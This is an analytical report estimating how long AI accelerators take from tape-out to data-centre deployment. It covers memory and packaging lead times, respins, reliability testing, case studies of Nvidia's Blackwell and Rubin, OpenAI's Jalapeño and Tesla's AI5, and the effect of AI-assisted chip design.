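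TrendForce estimated that HBM takes more than two quarters from wafer start to final packaging, 1.5 to 2 months longer than DDR5, the ordinary memory in servers and PCs (I-Connect007, *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%*). A February 2026 press report, reposted by Offshore as *Memory Big 3 HBM4 Competition Heats Up*, gave four months as the time needed to make the memory dies alone. The two figures are consistent if stacking, packaging and testing take about two more months.

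Logic dies take less time to make than memory. Including wafer test and dicing, a logic die is ready for packaging about three to five months after its wafer starts. The packager mounts the logic and memory on the interposer in the same step, so the memory maker must start its wafers one to three months before the foundry starts the logic. With a new design, mask making delays the logic wafers by a few weeks after tape-out, but the memory wafers should still start shortly before tape-out. An accelerator company therefore has to commit to a quantity of memory before it has a working chip. TrendForce found that buyers had placed most of their orders for 2024 early on and could cancel them only in limited circumstances.

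These durations apply to memory that the customer has already approved. A new generation first has to pass tests at Nvidia or another accelerator company, which checks that the stacks run at the required speed and survive heat and stress. In 2023, TrendForce estimated that this takes two quarters, according to I-Connect007's *Manufacturers Anticipate Completion of NVIDIA’s HBM3e Verification by 1Q24*. SK hynix took about that long with HBM3E, sending out samples in August 2023 and beginning mass production seven months later, in March 2024.

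HBM4 took longer. TrendForce reported that SK hynix finished its tape-out in the fourth quarter of 2024 and planned to deliver samples for customer certification in June 2025. Certification at Nvidia did not begin until October, and it uncovered defects in some circuits, so SK hynix had to change the design and send improved parts, according to TweakTown's *SK hynix makes 'significant' progress in NVIDIA's extensive HBM4 tests*. In January 2026, 12 to 15 months after the tape-out, TrendForce (2026) was still discussing which supplier would qualify first, and thought Samsung the most likely. Nvidia caused some of the delay by increasing its orders for Blackwell, which uses HBM3E, and revising the production schedule for Rubin, which needs HBM4.

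A failed approval can cause an even longer delay. A redesign of Micron's HBM4 might have taken up to nine months, according to a Korean newspaper report that TrendForce summarised in 2025. An accelerator company can protect itself by approving several suppliers, but each approval takes separate engineering work.

According to the report that Offshore reposted, the memory makers SK hynix, Samsung and Micron all put HBM4 wafers into volume production before they had official orders, because Nvidia could not otherwise have launched its accelerators on schedule. This shortens the wait, but if the approval tests then reveal a fault in the dies, the maker may have to throw away months of wafers.

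### From package to rack

The tested packages go to contract manufacturers. Nvidia's include Fabrinet, Foxconn and Wistron, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). The manufacturers solder the packages to circuit boards along with the parts that supply power, attach the cooling, and fit the boards into trays that slide into a rack. Workers then connect the rack's power, network and cooling and test it as a single machine. Bad solder joints, leaking coolant and loose cables can delay a rack, but most of these faults are repairable, and a faulty tray doesn't make the others unusable.

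Nvidia has given two different sets of figures for how long the installation takes. In January 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the time had fallen from two hours with Blackwell to five minutes with Vera Rubin, the system built around the Rubin chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO confirms Vera Rubin NVL72 is now in production*. In March he said it had fallen from two days to two hours, in a keynote transcript from NVIDIA (2026). The January figures probably refer to one tray and the March figures to a whole rack. A rack holds 18 computing trays, so at the January rates it would take 36 hours of work with Blackwell and an hour and a half with Vera Rubin.

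Huang said that removing the cables would make the manufacturing cycle dramatically shorter. The saving is less than two days per rack, which hardly matters after ten weeks of packaging and testing, but it lets the manufacturer build more racks with the same staff and floor space.

Soldering, board tests and the trial run of the full rack add time, and public figures for them are scarce. A reasonable guess is two to four weeks to get from finished package to finished rack, if the boards, cooling parts and network equipment are already in stock. If there is also no queue at any step, a finished logic wafer becomes part of a working server in about 10 to 18 weeks.

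## Debugging, redesign and qualification

The first packages of a new design go to the designer's laboratory, where engineers try to make them run. This work is called bring-up, and the first version of the chip is called A0. Wong and colleagues write that an A0 chip sometimes doesn't boot at all.

### Bring-up

Engineers apply power gradually and watch the current for signs of a short circuit. They then check the clocks and use a debug port to read and change values inside the chip. If that works, they load the firmware and test the parts one by one, including the connections to memory. Large breakout boards let them measure each signal with an oscilloscope. Automatic testers run thousands of test patterns that software generated during the design.

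Most of the chip's software exists by then. Programmers write it on emulators, machines that imitate the chip at about 50 MHz, and can start Linux on them months before the silicon arrives. A real chip running at 2 GHz covers as many clock cycles in a day as an emulator does in 40 days. This is one reason bring-up exposes faults that earlier checks missed. Another, according to Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study*, is that parts that pass their own tests can still fail together, for example when firmware, power control and a real workload interact.

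Next, engineers measure the chip's speed and power use. They raise the clock frequency at various voltages and temperatures until the chip makes errors, and repeat this on many chips because even chips from the same wafer differ. A chip that computes correctly can still need a redesign if it uses too much power at its target speed.

Firmware can work around many faults, usually with some loss of performance. Meanwhile the designer sends engineering samples on test boards to customers and software developers, who run their own programs and report further problems.

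Companies rarely publish how long each step takes. As a rough guide, the first boot takes hours or days if nothing serious is wrong, basic functional tests take two to six weeks, and full speed and power measurements take one to three months. Customer trials overlap with these and can last longer. *OpenAI's Jalapeño*, by Peddie, dates the chip's tape-out to November 2025. By 24 June 2026 the chip was running AI models at its target frequency and power, according to OpenAI (2026). Manufacturing must have taken most of those seven months.

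### Two sizes of respin

A fault that firmware cannot fix requires new masks. The number of masks depends on where the fault is, because a chip's transistors are in its bottom layers and the wiring that connects them is above.

Designers scatter unused circuit blocks, called spare cells, across the chip for small repairs. If a circuit turns out to be wrong, they can often fix it by rerouting wires through spare cells, without changing the transistors. This usually takes two to four new masks, compared with around 100 for a complete set, according to Eternal Learning's *Metal ECO flow*. Wong and colleagues call this kind of repair a minor stepping, which turns version A0 into A1. Before ordering the masks, engineers can try the repair on an existing chip by cutting and adding wires with an ion beam.

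A major stepping, such as from A0 to B0, changes the transistors too. The team has to repeat much of its checking and usually needs a full mask set, which costs tens of millions of dollars. Fabrication starts again with blank wafers.

A wiring repair can use wafers that are already half finished. According to a reader with chip-design experience who commented on a SemiAnalysis article, companies often finish only a few wafers of a new design at first and hold the rest just before the wiring starts. An AI processor with 19 wiring layers needs at least 38 masks for the wiring, because each layer takes one for the wires and one for the vertical connections beneath them. If the chip has 81 masks in total, a held wafer has already gone through 43. At 1.1 to 1.5 days per mask, the other 38 take six to eight weeks.

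The table adds up the time for one loop, from finding the fault to having packaged chips of the new version. The diagnosis and redesign times are assumptions, and the other rows use the mask, wafer and packaging times given earlier.

| Step | Wiring only, with held wafers | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and redesign (assumed) | 2–6 weeks | 4–12 weeks |
| New masks | 2.5–3.5 weeks | 2.5–3.5 weeks |
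| Fabrication | 6–8 weeks | 13–17 weeks |
| Wafer test, packaging and final test | 8–14 weeks | 8–14 weeks |
| Total | 18.5–31.5 weeks (4–7 months) | 27.5–46.5 weeks (6–11 months) |

Excluding the first row, a change to all layers takes 5.5 to 8 months. TechNode's *OpenAI's first AI chip to tape out at TSMC in first half* (2025), citing Reuters, gives about six months from tape-out to a finished chip, unless the customer pays for faster manufacturing. Priority at the foundry and the packager could cut several weeks from the times in both columns.

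If a company has held no wafers back, waiting for new ones would delay the repair of a wiring fault by about five weeks at most. Once its engineers have traced the fault to the wiring, the foundry can start new wafers with the old masks for the lower layers, which takes seven to nine weeks. Meanwhile, the redesign and the new masks take 4.5 to 9.5 weeks.

### How often first silicon works

Very few designs go into production without a respin. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, only 5% of participants working on chips of this general kind reported success with first silicon, down from 14.4% in 2024. The vast majority reported several versions before production. Siemens, which sells software for checking chip designs, runs the survey with Wilson Research Group.

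Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) surveyed 604 qualified participants. Of these, 320 worked on custom or standard chips and 284 on programmable chips, which need no new masks when the design changes. Most projects were behind schedule, and checking the design took about half of the project time.

Five per cent of the 320 participants is only 16 people. If the 320 were a random sample, the true share would probably lie between 3 and 7%, so chance alone can't explain the fall from 14.4%. A change in who took part might explain some of it. Siemens EDA reports particularly strong participation from people working on processors and AI accelerators, which are hard to get right. The fall is therefore a less reliable sign of an industry-wide trend, but the 5% is more relevant to accelerators.

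Siemens recruited participants the same way in 2024 and 2026 but differently before that, so the older first-silicon success rates are harder to compare with the recent ones. Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* gives the older rates as 32% in 2020 and 24% in 2022. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that the 2024 decline was especially sharp among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, including the large cloud companies.

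Many teams plan a respin, so needing one does not always mean that something went badly wrong. A team that changes two masks to save some power counts as a failure, just like a team whose chip never booted. Logic errors are still a major cause of respins, but participants also blamed firmware, security, power, clocks and timing.

### What a respin adds to the expected time

Suppose a design takes a time T if the first version works, a respin takes one loop of length R, and the chance of needing a respin is p. With at most one respin,

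expected time = (1 − p) × T + p × (T + R) = T + p × R

The table assumes that T is 12 months and uses the midpoints of the two loops, 5.5 and 8.5 months, for R.

| Chance of a respin | Wiring only (R = 5.5 months) | All layers (R = 8.5 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.4 months | 14.1 months |
| 50% | 14.8 months | 16.3 months |
| 95% | 17.2 months | 20.1 months |

The bottom row, which corresponds to the Siemens survey, is too optimistic for a team that needs more than one respin. If the second version also has a 50% chance of failing, the expected number of loops rises from 0.95 to about 1.4, and the expected time rises from 17.2 months to 19.8.

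The formula gives an average, which may not match any actual project. With a 50% chance of a wiring respin, half the projects take 12 months, half take 17.5, and none takes the average of 14.8. The formula also counts the delay twice if T comes from a schedule that already includes a respin. For example, a company that promises a chip in 18 months may have planned for a 12-month best case plus one respin.

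### Reliability qualification

A chip that works in the laboratory might still wear out after a year, so engineers age a sample of chips by running them for weeks at high temperature and usually at raised voltage. JEDEC, the industry's standards body, has published requirements for this test and for tests of resistance to humidity and to repeated heating and cooling.

The ageing test on chips for cars and aircraft takes 1,000 hours, or about 42 days. The usual three to seven days of testing covers both ageing samples and the shorter burn-in of production units, so a buyer of data-centre hardware may well want more than a week of testing on a new design.

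Heat speeds up many of the chemical and physical processes that wear out a chip. Engineers estimate the effect with a formula named after the chemist Svante Arrhenius:

acceleration = exp[(E / k) × (1 / θ₁ − 1 / θ₂)]

Here θ₁ is the temperature in normal use and θ₂ the temperature in the test, both in kelvin. k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is the energy needed to set off the process, often assumed to be 0.7 electronvolts. For a chip that normally runs at 55°C, a test at 125°C speeds up ageing about 78 times, so 1,000 hours represent almost nine years. For an accelerator that runs at 80°C, the factor is only about 13.5, and the same test represents about 18 months. Raising the voltage speeds up ageing further. A hotter test would too, but it can also cause failures that would never happen in normal use.

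The number of chips tested matters as well as the number of hours. If 1% of chips were going to fail, a sample of 230 would all survive the test only about one time in ten, so a test of that size with no failures gives 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Some of the units tested will be worth tens of thousands of dollars each.

Different tests can run at the same time on different chips. Two to three months is a reasonable estimate for a programme with a 1,000-hour test, including preparation and examination of the chips afterwards. A failure makes the programme longer, because engineers have to find the cause and repeat the affected tests, perhaps after a respin.

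### Starting volume production early

The cautious course is to finish qualification before starting the volume wafers. A volume batch takes five to six months, so the first products would appear seven to nine months after qualification began. A company that starts its wafers when testing begins saves two to three months, but may have to scrap them if the tests reveal a fault.

Nvidia probably started volume wafers for Rubin early. If the gap between working samples and first production shipments was close to the minimum of eight months, they must have started within about three months of first silicon, when many tests would still have been running.

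Whether the gamble pays depends on the chance q that the wafers turn out to be useless, the profit V from selling earlier, and the loss C if the company has to scrap them. Starting early is better on average if

q < V / (V + C)

A three-month delay can cost billions of dollars, so $1 billion is a cautious value for V. If the company starts 5,000 wafers at $20,000 each, C is $100 million, and the company should start early unless the chance of failure is above 91%.

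When wafers are scarce, scrapping the same 5,000 wafers also loses the profit the company could have made by using them for an older accelerator. At 30 units per wafer and $20,000 profit per unit, that loss is another $3 billion, which lowers the limit from 91% to about 24%. These amounts are illustrative, but a company with a good older product and too few wafers has reason to be more careful.

The company can also start the wafers and hold most of them before the wiring layers are added. The held wafers can still be used if the fault is in the wiring, but not if it is in the transistors. Holding them delays the finished chips, because a held wafer still needs six to eight weeks of fabrication.

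### The Blackwell delay

Nvidia announced its Blackwell generation in March 2024. In May, according to CIO Dive, it told investors that production shipments would start in its second fiscal quarter, which ended on 28 July, and increase in the third, and that customers would have data centres running in the fourth.

At the beginning of August, The Information reported a delay of three months or more to Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, citing two unnamed sources, according to CRN's *Nvidia Delays Next-Gen Blackwell GPUs Due To Design Issues*. According to a longer excerpt of the report in a forum post, *Why the Blackwell delay?*, TSMC needed another test run before mass production, and finding a significant flaw so late was highly unusual.

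Two days after the first report, *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* (Patel, Chu and Nishball, 2024) traced the problem to Blackwell's CoWoS-L package, which could warp when heated. The article also reported rumours that Nvidia had to redesign the package's silicon bridges and the processor die's top wiring layers and solder bumps.

Nvidia confirmed part of this on 28 August, when its *Form 8-K* (2024) reported that it had changed the mask of the Blackwell processor "to improve production yield". It had shipped samples to customers in the quarter to July and expected production to increase from the fourth quarter. Jensen Huang told analysts that no functional changes had been necessary, according to Quartz. *Nvidia's design flaw with Blackwell AI chips now fixed, CEO says* (Gronholt-Pedersen and Mukherjee, 2024) reports that in October Huang called the problem a design flaw that was "100% Nvidia's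 fault" and said that the chips worked but the yield was low.

The two accounts are compatible. If warping damaged the joints between the die and the interposer, new bumps and top wiring could raise the yield without changing what the chip computes. But Nvidia's statements do not show how much of the trouble came from the die and how much from the package.

The repair seems to have been the smaller kind. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Blackwell Overcomes Delays, as GB200 Reportedly Sets for December Mass Production*, summarising a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the fix changed six mask layers and avoided a new tape-out. Nvidia had solved the problem by July, and the corrected chips were due about three months later, in late October. This is slightly less than the 16.5 weeks in the wiring column, which excludes diagnosis and redesign. A change near the top of the chip leaves fewer layers to process,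 and a customer of Nvidia's size can presumably get priority.

The length of the delay depends on which event one measures.

| Event | First plan | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| Start of mass production at TSMC, as reported by The Information | Third quarter of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2024 |
| First production shipments, according to Nvidia | May–July 2024 | November 2024–January 2025 |
| Delivery of the first full racks with 72 processors, according to Culpium's *Nvidia's Blackwell Back on Track. Servers Ship in December* | Early November 2024 | First week of December 2024, after an interim forecast of January |

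Nvidia's schedule moved by two quarters, while the racks were only about a month late. Some of the difference may come from the wording, since a company can ship a small number of production chips long before its partners can build complete racks. Patel and colleagues expected the problem to reduce volumes more than it delayed the first deliveries. TSMC was also short of CoWoS-L capacity and still converting older packaging lines, so supply would have been limited even if the chip had had no flaws.

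Blackwell was in full production by 20 November, and Nvidia had shipped 13,000 samples in the quarter to October, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024). Nvidia expected Blackwell revenue for the quarter to January 2025 to exceed its earlier estimate of several billion dollars, according to Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia feeds Wall Street's craving for Blackwell numbers*. TrendForce's summary put large deliveries to server makers in the first quarter of 2025.

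Nvidia evidently began building Blackwell in quantity before the yield was good enough. Its gross margin fell from 78.4% to 75.1% in the quarter to July 2024, which it attributed mainly to write-downs of low-yielding Blackwell material and a higher share of new products. Game Industry Library puts the write-downs at $908 million, although that figure may include other products. Even that was only 3% of the quarter's revenue, and sales of the older Hopper chips were still growing.

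## How short the whole journey can be

If a design has no faults and no supplier has a queue, an accelerator can go from tape-out to a data centre in a little over 11 months, so the common claim that a frozen design needs about a year at best is roughly right. One respin raises the 11 months to between 15 and 17. A company that takes a risk on untested wafers could in theory save almost three months.

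### Adding up the stages

The total lead time depends only on the critical path, the chain of stages that each hold up the next. Memory stacks, interposers, substrates, circuit boards and much of the software don't lengthen it if work on them starts early enough.

| Stage on the critical path | Best case | Typical case | Work that overlaps with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First masks | 2.5 weeks | 3 weeks | Memory wafers, already under way |
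| First wafers | 13 weeks | 15 weeks | Masks for higher layers, interposers, software on emulators |
| Test and packaging of the samples | 8 weeks | 10 weeks | Test boards, more software |
| Bring-up before the next decision | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | Start of reliability tests |
| Redesign and new masks | None | 11 weeks | Customer trials of the first version |
| Volume wafers | 13 weeks | 15 weeks | Rest of bring-up and reliability tests |
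| Test and packaging of the product | 8 weeks | 10 weeks | Boards, cooling parts and racks |
| Server assembly | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | Packaging of later batches |
| Shipment | 1 week | 2 weeks | Assembly of later racks |
| Total | 49.5 weeks (11.4 months) | 75 weeks (17.3 months) | |

The best case uses the shortest estimate for each stage. The company orders volume wafers after two weeks of bring-up, before it knows whether the chip will pass its reliability tests. The typical case uses values from the middle of each range and includes one respin that changes all the layers. The company starts the volume wafers as soon as it has the new masks, before seeing a sample of the corrected chip. The bring-up times in both columns are assumptions about how much evidence a company wants before spending the money.

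Fabrication and packaging, each done twice, take 42 of the 49.5 weeks in the best case. Everything else, from masks to shipping, takes the remaining 15% of the time.

Reliability qualification isn't listed as a separate stage because it can run while the volume wafers are being made and packaged. It takes two to three months, even with a 1,000-hour test, while the volume wafers take almost five months to become finished packages. A company that finishes qualification before ordering those wafers adds about two months, which brings the best case to 13 or 14 months. In the typical case, the company may also have to repeat some reliability tests on the corrected chip, and the 75 weeks don't include time for that.

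If a respin fixes a fault in the wiring, the foundry can process the lower layers of the volume wafers during the redesign, which brings the typical total down to about 64 weeks, or 15 months. A cautious company that changes all the layers and waits for corrected samples before ordering in volume adds 27 weeks, and its first product arrives almost two years after tape-out.

Two measures could shorten even the best case. Priority for the first wafers might save five weeks. The company could also start its volume wafers right after the samples and hold them just before the wiring layers. Once the samples work, the held wafers need only six more weeks in the factory instead of 13. Both measures together would reduce the total to 37.5 weeks, or less than nine months. However, a fault in the transistors would ruin every held wafer, and 95% of participants working on comparable chips in Siemens'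 survey reported at least one respin.

### What companies have disclosed

Few public timelines are complete enough to check these totals. Dates marked "reported" in the table come from journalists or analysts. The others come from the companies, sometimes through press summaries.

| Chip | Tape-out | First silicon | Volume production | First deployment | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | By 22 August 2025 | By November 2025 | Shipments from the quarter that opened on 27 July 2026 | Engineering samples at CoreWeave by July 2026 (reported) | At least 11 months from tape-out to production shipments |
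| OpenAI and Broadcom Jalapeño | November 2025 (reported) | About May 2026 (reported) | Gradually during 2027 (reported) | By the end of 2026 (planned) | About 13 months from tape-out to first deployment |
| Tesla AI5, TSMC version | Announced in April 2026, probably earlier | Sample shown in mid-April 2026 | 2027 (reported) | No date | A year or more from tape-out to volume production |

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and AMD announce when their TPU, Maia, Trainium, MTIA and Instinct chips become available but rarely say when they taped out the designs. Their launch dates therefore show how often they release chips, but not how long each chip took to make.

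The small sample probably also makes the industry look faster than it is, because companies like to publish fast schedules and a stalled programme may never have a date to report. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) remarks that the custom-chip programmes of Meta and Microsoft have made little progress, although both companies started long before OpenAI.

#### Nvidia Rubin

Rubin is the best test of the one-year claim because Nvidia has more experience and buying power than anyone else. On 22 August 2025, Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had already taped out six chips for Rubin, according to TrendForce's *Jensen Huang Visits Taiwan as Rubin Trial Production Nears* (2025). Later that month, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the chips were "in fab", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out*. All six had come back from the manufacturers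 by early January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Rubin Chips Are on Track, Demand Is Strong* (2026).

Production shipments began no earlier than 27 July 2026, and on 25 August Shan and colleagues wrote that systems were just starting to reach customers. That is 11 to 12 months after Huang's remark. The time from tape-out to shipment must be somewhat longer, since he was speaking of tape-outs that had already happened. First silicon was back by November 2025. If that means packaged chips, the processor probably taped out between early June and mid-July 2025, depending on how much priority its first wafers had, and shipments would have begun about 12 to 14 months later.

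Shan and colleagues give a later starting point, October 2025, when they say Nvidia taped out Rubin's CoWoS design, meaning the complete package. That leaves only 9 to 11 months before shipments. A company can finish the package design after the dies because interposers take less time to make. It is hard to see how Nvidia could have had packaged silicon in November if it finished designing the package in October, though the first samples may have used an earlier version. The logic dies determine the lead time, so it is better to measure from their tape-out.

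Rubin's early shipments were more than a token quantity. According to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, Vera Rubin generated $20 billion in its first quarter, nearly a fifth of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that NVIDIA reported. This matched the company's forecast, which Tom's Hardware reported in August in *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*.

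TSMC had to start the logic wafers by February or early March for Nvidia to ship at the end of July or in August. TrendForce's August 2025 article, citing Taiwan's Liberty Times, gave the plan as trial production in October 2025, a final design by March 2026 and mass production from the second quarter. If Nvidia kept to that plan, it started some of its volume wafers before it considered the design final. This looks like the best case for that gamble, and Nvidia still needed about a year.

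Some customers had Rubin hardware earlier. The cloud company CoreWeave was running engineering samples in July, and Nvidia published performance results from them. An announcement of a first installation can therefore come weeks or months before anyone can buy the product. In principle, a company that skipped bring-up and the second pass through the factory could put its first samples into a server about six months after tape-out.

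#### Tesla AI5

Tesla's AI5, a chip for cars, robots and data centres, shows how loosely companies use the word "tape-out". Elon Musk announced the tape-out in April 2026, and TrendForce's *Musk Confirms AI5 Tape-Out, but Wrong TSMC Tag Triggers Social Media Mix-Up* cites a report that mass production would begin in 2027, about a year later. But Musk also showed a first sample in April, too soon for a chip whose layout had only just gone to the foundry. If the sample was a working chip, Tesla must have taped it out by about the end of 2025.

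Both TSMC and Samsung will make AI5. The Samsung version apparently taped out several months after the TSMC one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry*. The sample module had a fairly small processor die and 12 ordinary memory packages on an organic substrate. AI5 therefore seems to need neither HBM nor CoWoS, which should shorten packaging by at least several weeks. The reported schedule is still no shorter than Rubin's. Longer reliability tests for cars explain part of this. Musk also expects to make AI5 in very large numbers, so Tesla may want more finished chips before it calls production "volume".

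### Jalapeño and its nine months

OpenAI described Jalapeño at its launch in June 2026 as "developed from design to production in nine months". The same announcement gives the end point as manufacturing tape-out, so the nine months ended before TSMC had made any wafers.

The starting point is also debatable. According to Shan and colleagues, design work began in the middle of 2024, and OpenAI needed about 16 months from hiring the first team members to the tape-out in November 2025. Tom's Hardware reported in October 2025 that OpenAI and Broadcom had been working together for more than 18 months. The table compares the possible starting points, assuming OpenAI installs the first systems in December 2026.

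| Starting point | Time to tape-out | Time to first deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Work with Broadcom begins, by April 2024 | At least 19 months | At least 32 months |
| OpenAI hires the first team members, mid-2024 | About 16 months | About 29 months |
| Initial design of the chip, about February 2025 | 9 months | About 22 months |
| Tape-out, November 2025 | None | About 13 months |

Futurum's range of 18 to 24 months, which the industry considers fast, covers the time from concept to tape-out. Jalapeño falls within that range when measured from the start of the work with Broadcom. Nine months is still impressive for turning an initial design into a finished layout, but a fair comparison would measure rival projects from the same point.

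Jalapeño moved at an ordinary pace after tape-out. By 25 August 2026 the engineers had been working with actual silicon for three months, so the first samples must have arrived in late May, six months after tape-out. The critical path to first silicon takes 5.4 months in the best case and 6.4 in the typical case.

During bring-up, the samples ran one of OpenAI's own models at the intended speed and power within about a month. Before the chip existed, OpenAI could test its software on a simulator that predicts the real hardware's performance to within 5%, according to Shan and colleagues. They also saw the chip run their benchmark in OpenAI's laboratory.

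Jalapeño is nevertheless getting a respin. Its B0 version was already at the foundry in August, with about 25% more performance per watt than A0. B0 seems meant more to improve the chip than to fix serious faults, because A0 worked well enough to beat Nvidia's Blackwell on that benchmark. OpenAI had about 13 weeks between the first samples and the date of the article to find what to change, redesign the chip and get new masks. That is close to the upper end of the usual 6.5 to 15.5 weeks for a change to all the layers.

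If TSMC started the B0 wafers in August without priority, the first finished packages would appear around the turn of the year at the earliest. The systems OpenAI wants to install in 2026 would then have to use A0 chips or a very small number of B0 chips. OpenAI's statements are consistent with this. According to its *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), the company was still working on production qualification in August and planned to begin deployment by the end of the year. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reported that OpenAI expected only a limited number of systems in 2026 and more capacity in 2027.

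Shan and colleagues expect production to increase gradually over 2027, with most of the output near the end of the year. So the first few systems take about 13 months from tape-out, but most of the chips take about two years. Nvidia, by contrast, reached large volumes within a quarter of its first shipments. OpenAI is a new customer with its first chip, and Futurum points out that Jalapeño competes with other companies' accelerators for the same packaging lines.

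### A new chip every year

A company can release a chip every year even if each one takes three, because its teams work on several generations at once. Little's law, which links queues and cycle times in a factory, also applies to projects:

generations in progress = releases per year × years per generation

A fast design takes 18 to 24 months to reach tape-out. Delivery follows 11 to 17 months later, for a total of 29 to 41 months per generation. A company that releases one generation a year therefore needs an average of 2.4 to 3.4 generations in progress at once.

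OpenAI is already working this way. In August 2026, while Jalapeño was still in qualification, it described its second generation as "deep in development" and the third as "taking shape". When Musk announced the tape-out of AI5, he said work on the next chip, AI6, and on Dojo 3, a supercomputer processor, was on schedule.

Overlapping work on successive chips suits the way engineers specialise. A chip's architects have little left to do once others are turning their plan into a layout, so they can start on the next chip. The layout engineers become free at tape-out, and the bring-up team gets busy about six months later. A serious fault disrupts this schedule because the engineers who have to fix the old chip are by then supposed to be working on its successor.

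Overlapping generations also slow learning. Suppose a company tapes out a new chip every 12 months. The first silicon of one generation arrives about six months before the next tape-out, which is early enough to correct a faulty circuit in the successor but usually too late to change its basic structure. Customers receive the product 11 to 17 months after its tape-out, when the successor is about to go to the foundry or has already gone. Lessons from running the product in a data centre can therefore influence only the generation after the successor.

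An annual release schedule is also a poor guide to how quickly a company can respond to a change in demand. If a new kind of AI model needs twice as much memory, a company with a chip at tape-out can't add that memory without redoing much of the work. It can adapt a later generation, but that chip may be two years or more from delivery.

### Whether the year can shrink

The best argument that lead times will fall is that AI now does part of the design work. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware programme, told an industry event that his engineers start hundreds of AI agents that work overnight to verify designs, speed up circuits that are too slow and reduce chip area, according to Futurum. The agents read the logs, look for the cause of a problem, adjust the design tools' settings and try again.

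OpenAI published more details on 18 November 2026. According to 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑* (2026), a Chinese news report on the publication, the company began using GPT-4o on Jalapeño in early 2025. One redesigned multiplier was about 15% smaller and needed one clock cycle instead of two. In total, the models' changes reduced logic-cell area by about 13% in the vector arithmetic units and 10% in the matrix arithmetic units, and tests on the finished silicon confirmed the improvements. In August, Shan and colleagues had reported a reduction of 8% for the vector units.

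OpenAI reports faster design work as well as smaller circuits. It worked with AMD, using its models to rewrite the code that describes important blocks of a flagship GPU. The changes improved power, performance and area by up to 14%, on blocks that AMD's engineers had already optimised heavily. OpenAI says this amounts to a year of normal design progress in less than five months. AMD has put some of the changes into a design that it recently sent for manufacturing. If AMD sent it in October or November 2026, then judging by the critical path, the product will ship no earlier than about September 2027, and more probably in early 2028.

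The models are also becoming able to do more than improve existing circuits. OpenAI has asked them to design a small processor core from a specification. Early work on Jalapeño relied on GPT-4o, which is far weaker than the models of late 2026, so the chip's nine months is probably not the minimum.

Accounts differ on how much of the speed came from AI. In August OpenAI credited AI with "enabling the team" to reach tape-out in nine months. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026) recounts a Business Insider interview in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more modest claim. He said the models had started from components engineers had already optimised, searched for better versions and taken weeks off the schedule. Futurum attributes much of the speed to Broadcom, which brought a decade of experience with custom accelerators and advanced packaging. Broadcom introduced its newest packaging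 platform in December 2024 and began production shipments 14 months later, in February 2026. A customer that uses such technology does not have to develop it during its own project.

Jalapeño also has only one large compute die, whereas AMD and Nvidia increasingly use several, as Tom's Hardware noted in June. Futurum considers the second generation the real test. If it reaches tape-out faster than the first, AI-assisted design has probably changed the normal pace of chip development.

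Faster design would not shorten the time after tape-out. If OpenAI had halved its nine-month design phase, the time from initial design to first deployment would have dropped from 22 months to 17.5, including the same 13 months after tape-out.

AI could shorten those 13 months by preventing respins. If better verification lowered the chance of a respin from 95% to 50%, the expected lead time would fall by about 2.5 months for respins that change only the wiring and 3.8 months for those that change all layers. This is the largest achievable saving, but there is little evidence for it yet. Jalapeño went to a second version despite its AI-assisted design. If verification becomes faster, companies may also use the time saved to attempt more complicated chips, which would raise the chance of faults again.

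AI is more likely to save time on software. OpenAI's engineers used its Codex coding agent to get three AI models with downloadable weights running well on Jalapeño within two months, although these were not in the original production plan. For some parts of one model, the AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as human experts' code. Shan and colleagues saw throughput more than double in some settings in less than two weeks. Faster programming makes an accelerator useful sooner after it arrives. It can also let the team order volume wafers earlier, because they can run realistic workloads on the first samples almost immediately. In the best case, though, there are only two weeks of bring-up left to cut.

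The time in the factory is harder to reduce. An 81-layer wafer needs 17 to 54 days of processing but spends 13 weeks in the factory even in the best case, so it waits for at least five of those weeks. If a foundry eliminated all waiting in both passes, the best-case total would fall by 10 to 21 weeks, to between 6.5 and 9 months. A foundry can achieve part of that for a few sample wafers by giving them priority. Eliminating the queues for volume production would mean leaving much of the factory idle, which would be ruinously expensive.

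Packaging has similar limits. Resin takes time to harden, and each package has to stay in the tester for the full test. More ovens and testers increase the number of packages finished each week, but they don't shorten the time each package needs.

Reliability testing would become the next bottleneck. A 1,000-hour test lasts six weeks however many chips the company tests at once, and extra heat can speed it up only to a limited degree. At present the test adds no delay because it runs while the volume wafers are being made. If those wafers took only 2.5 weeks to make and eight weeks to package, they would be ready at about the same time as a two- to three-month qualification programme finished, and any faster production would leave finished accelerators waiting for approval.

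## How a packaging shortage adds months

The best case of 11 months from tape-out to delivery assumes that a packaging line is free as soon as the logic dies and memory arrive. TSMC has been short of CoWoS packaging capacity for most of the time since 2023, so many orders have had to wait. The wait depends on the size of the backlog and on which customers reserved capacity in advance.

### From missing capacity to waiting time

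Suppose packagers can process 100,000 CoWoS wafers a month and customers order 125,000. The backlog grows by 25,000 wafers a month and after six months reaches 150,000, or 1.5 months of output. A new order at the end of the queue therefore takes 1.5 months longer than it did before the shortage. In general,

extra wait = (monthly orders − monthly output) × months of shortage / monthly output

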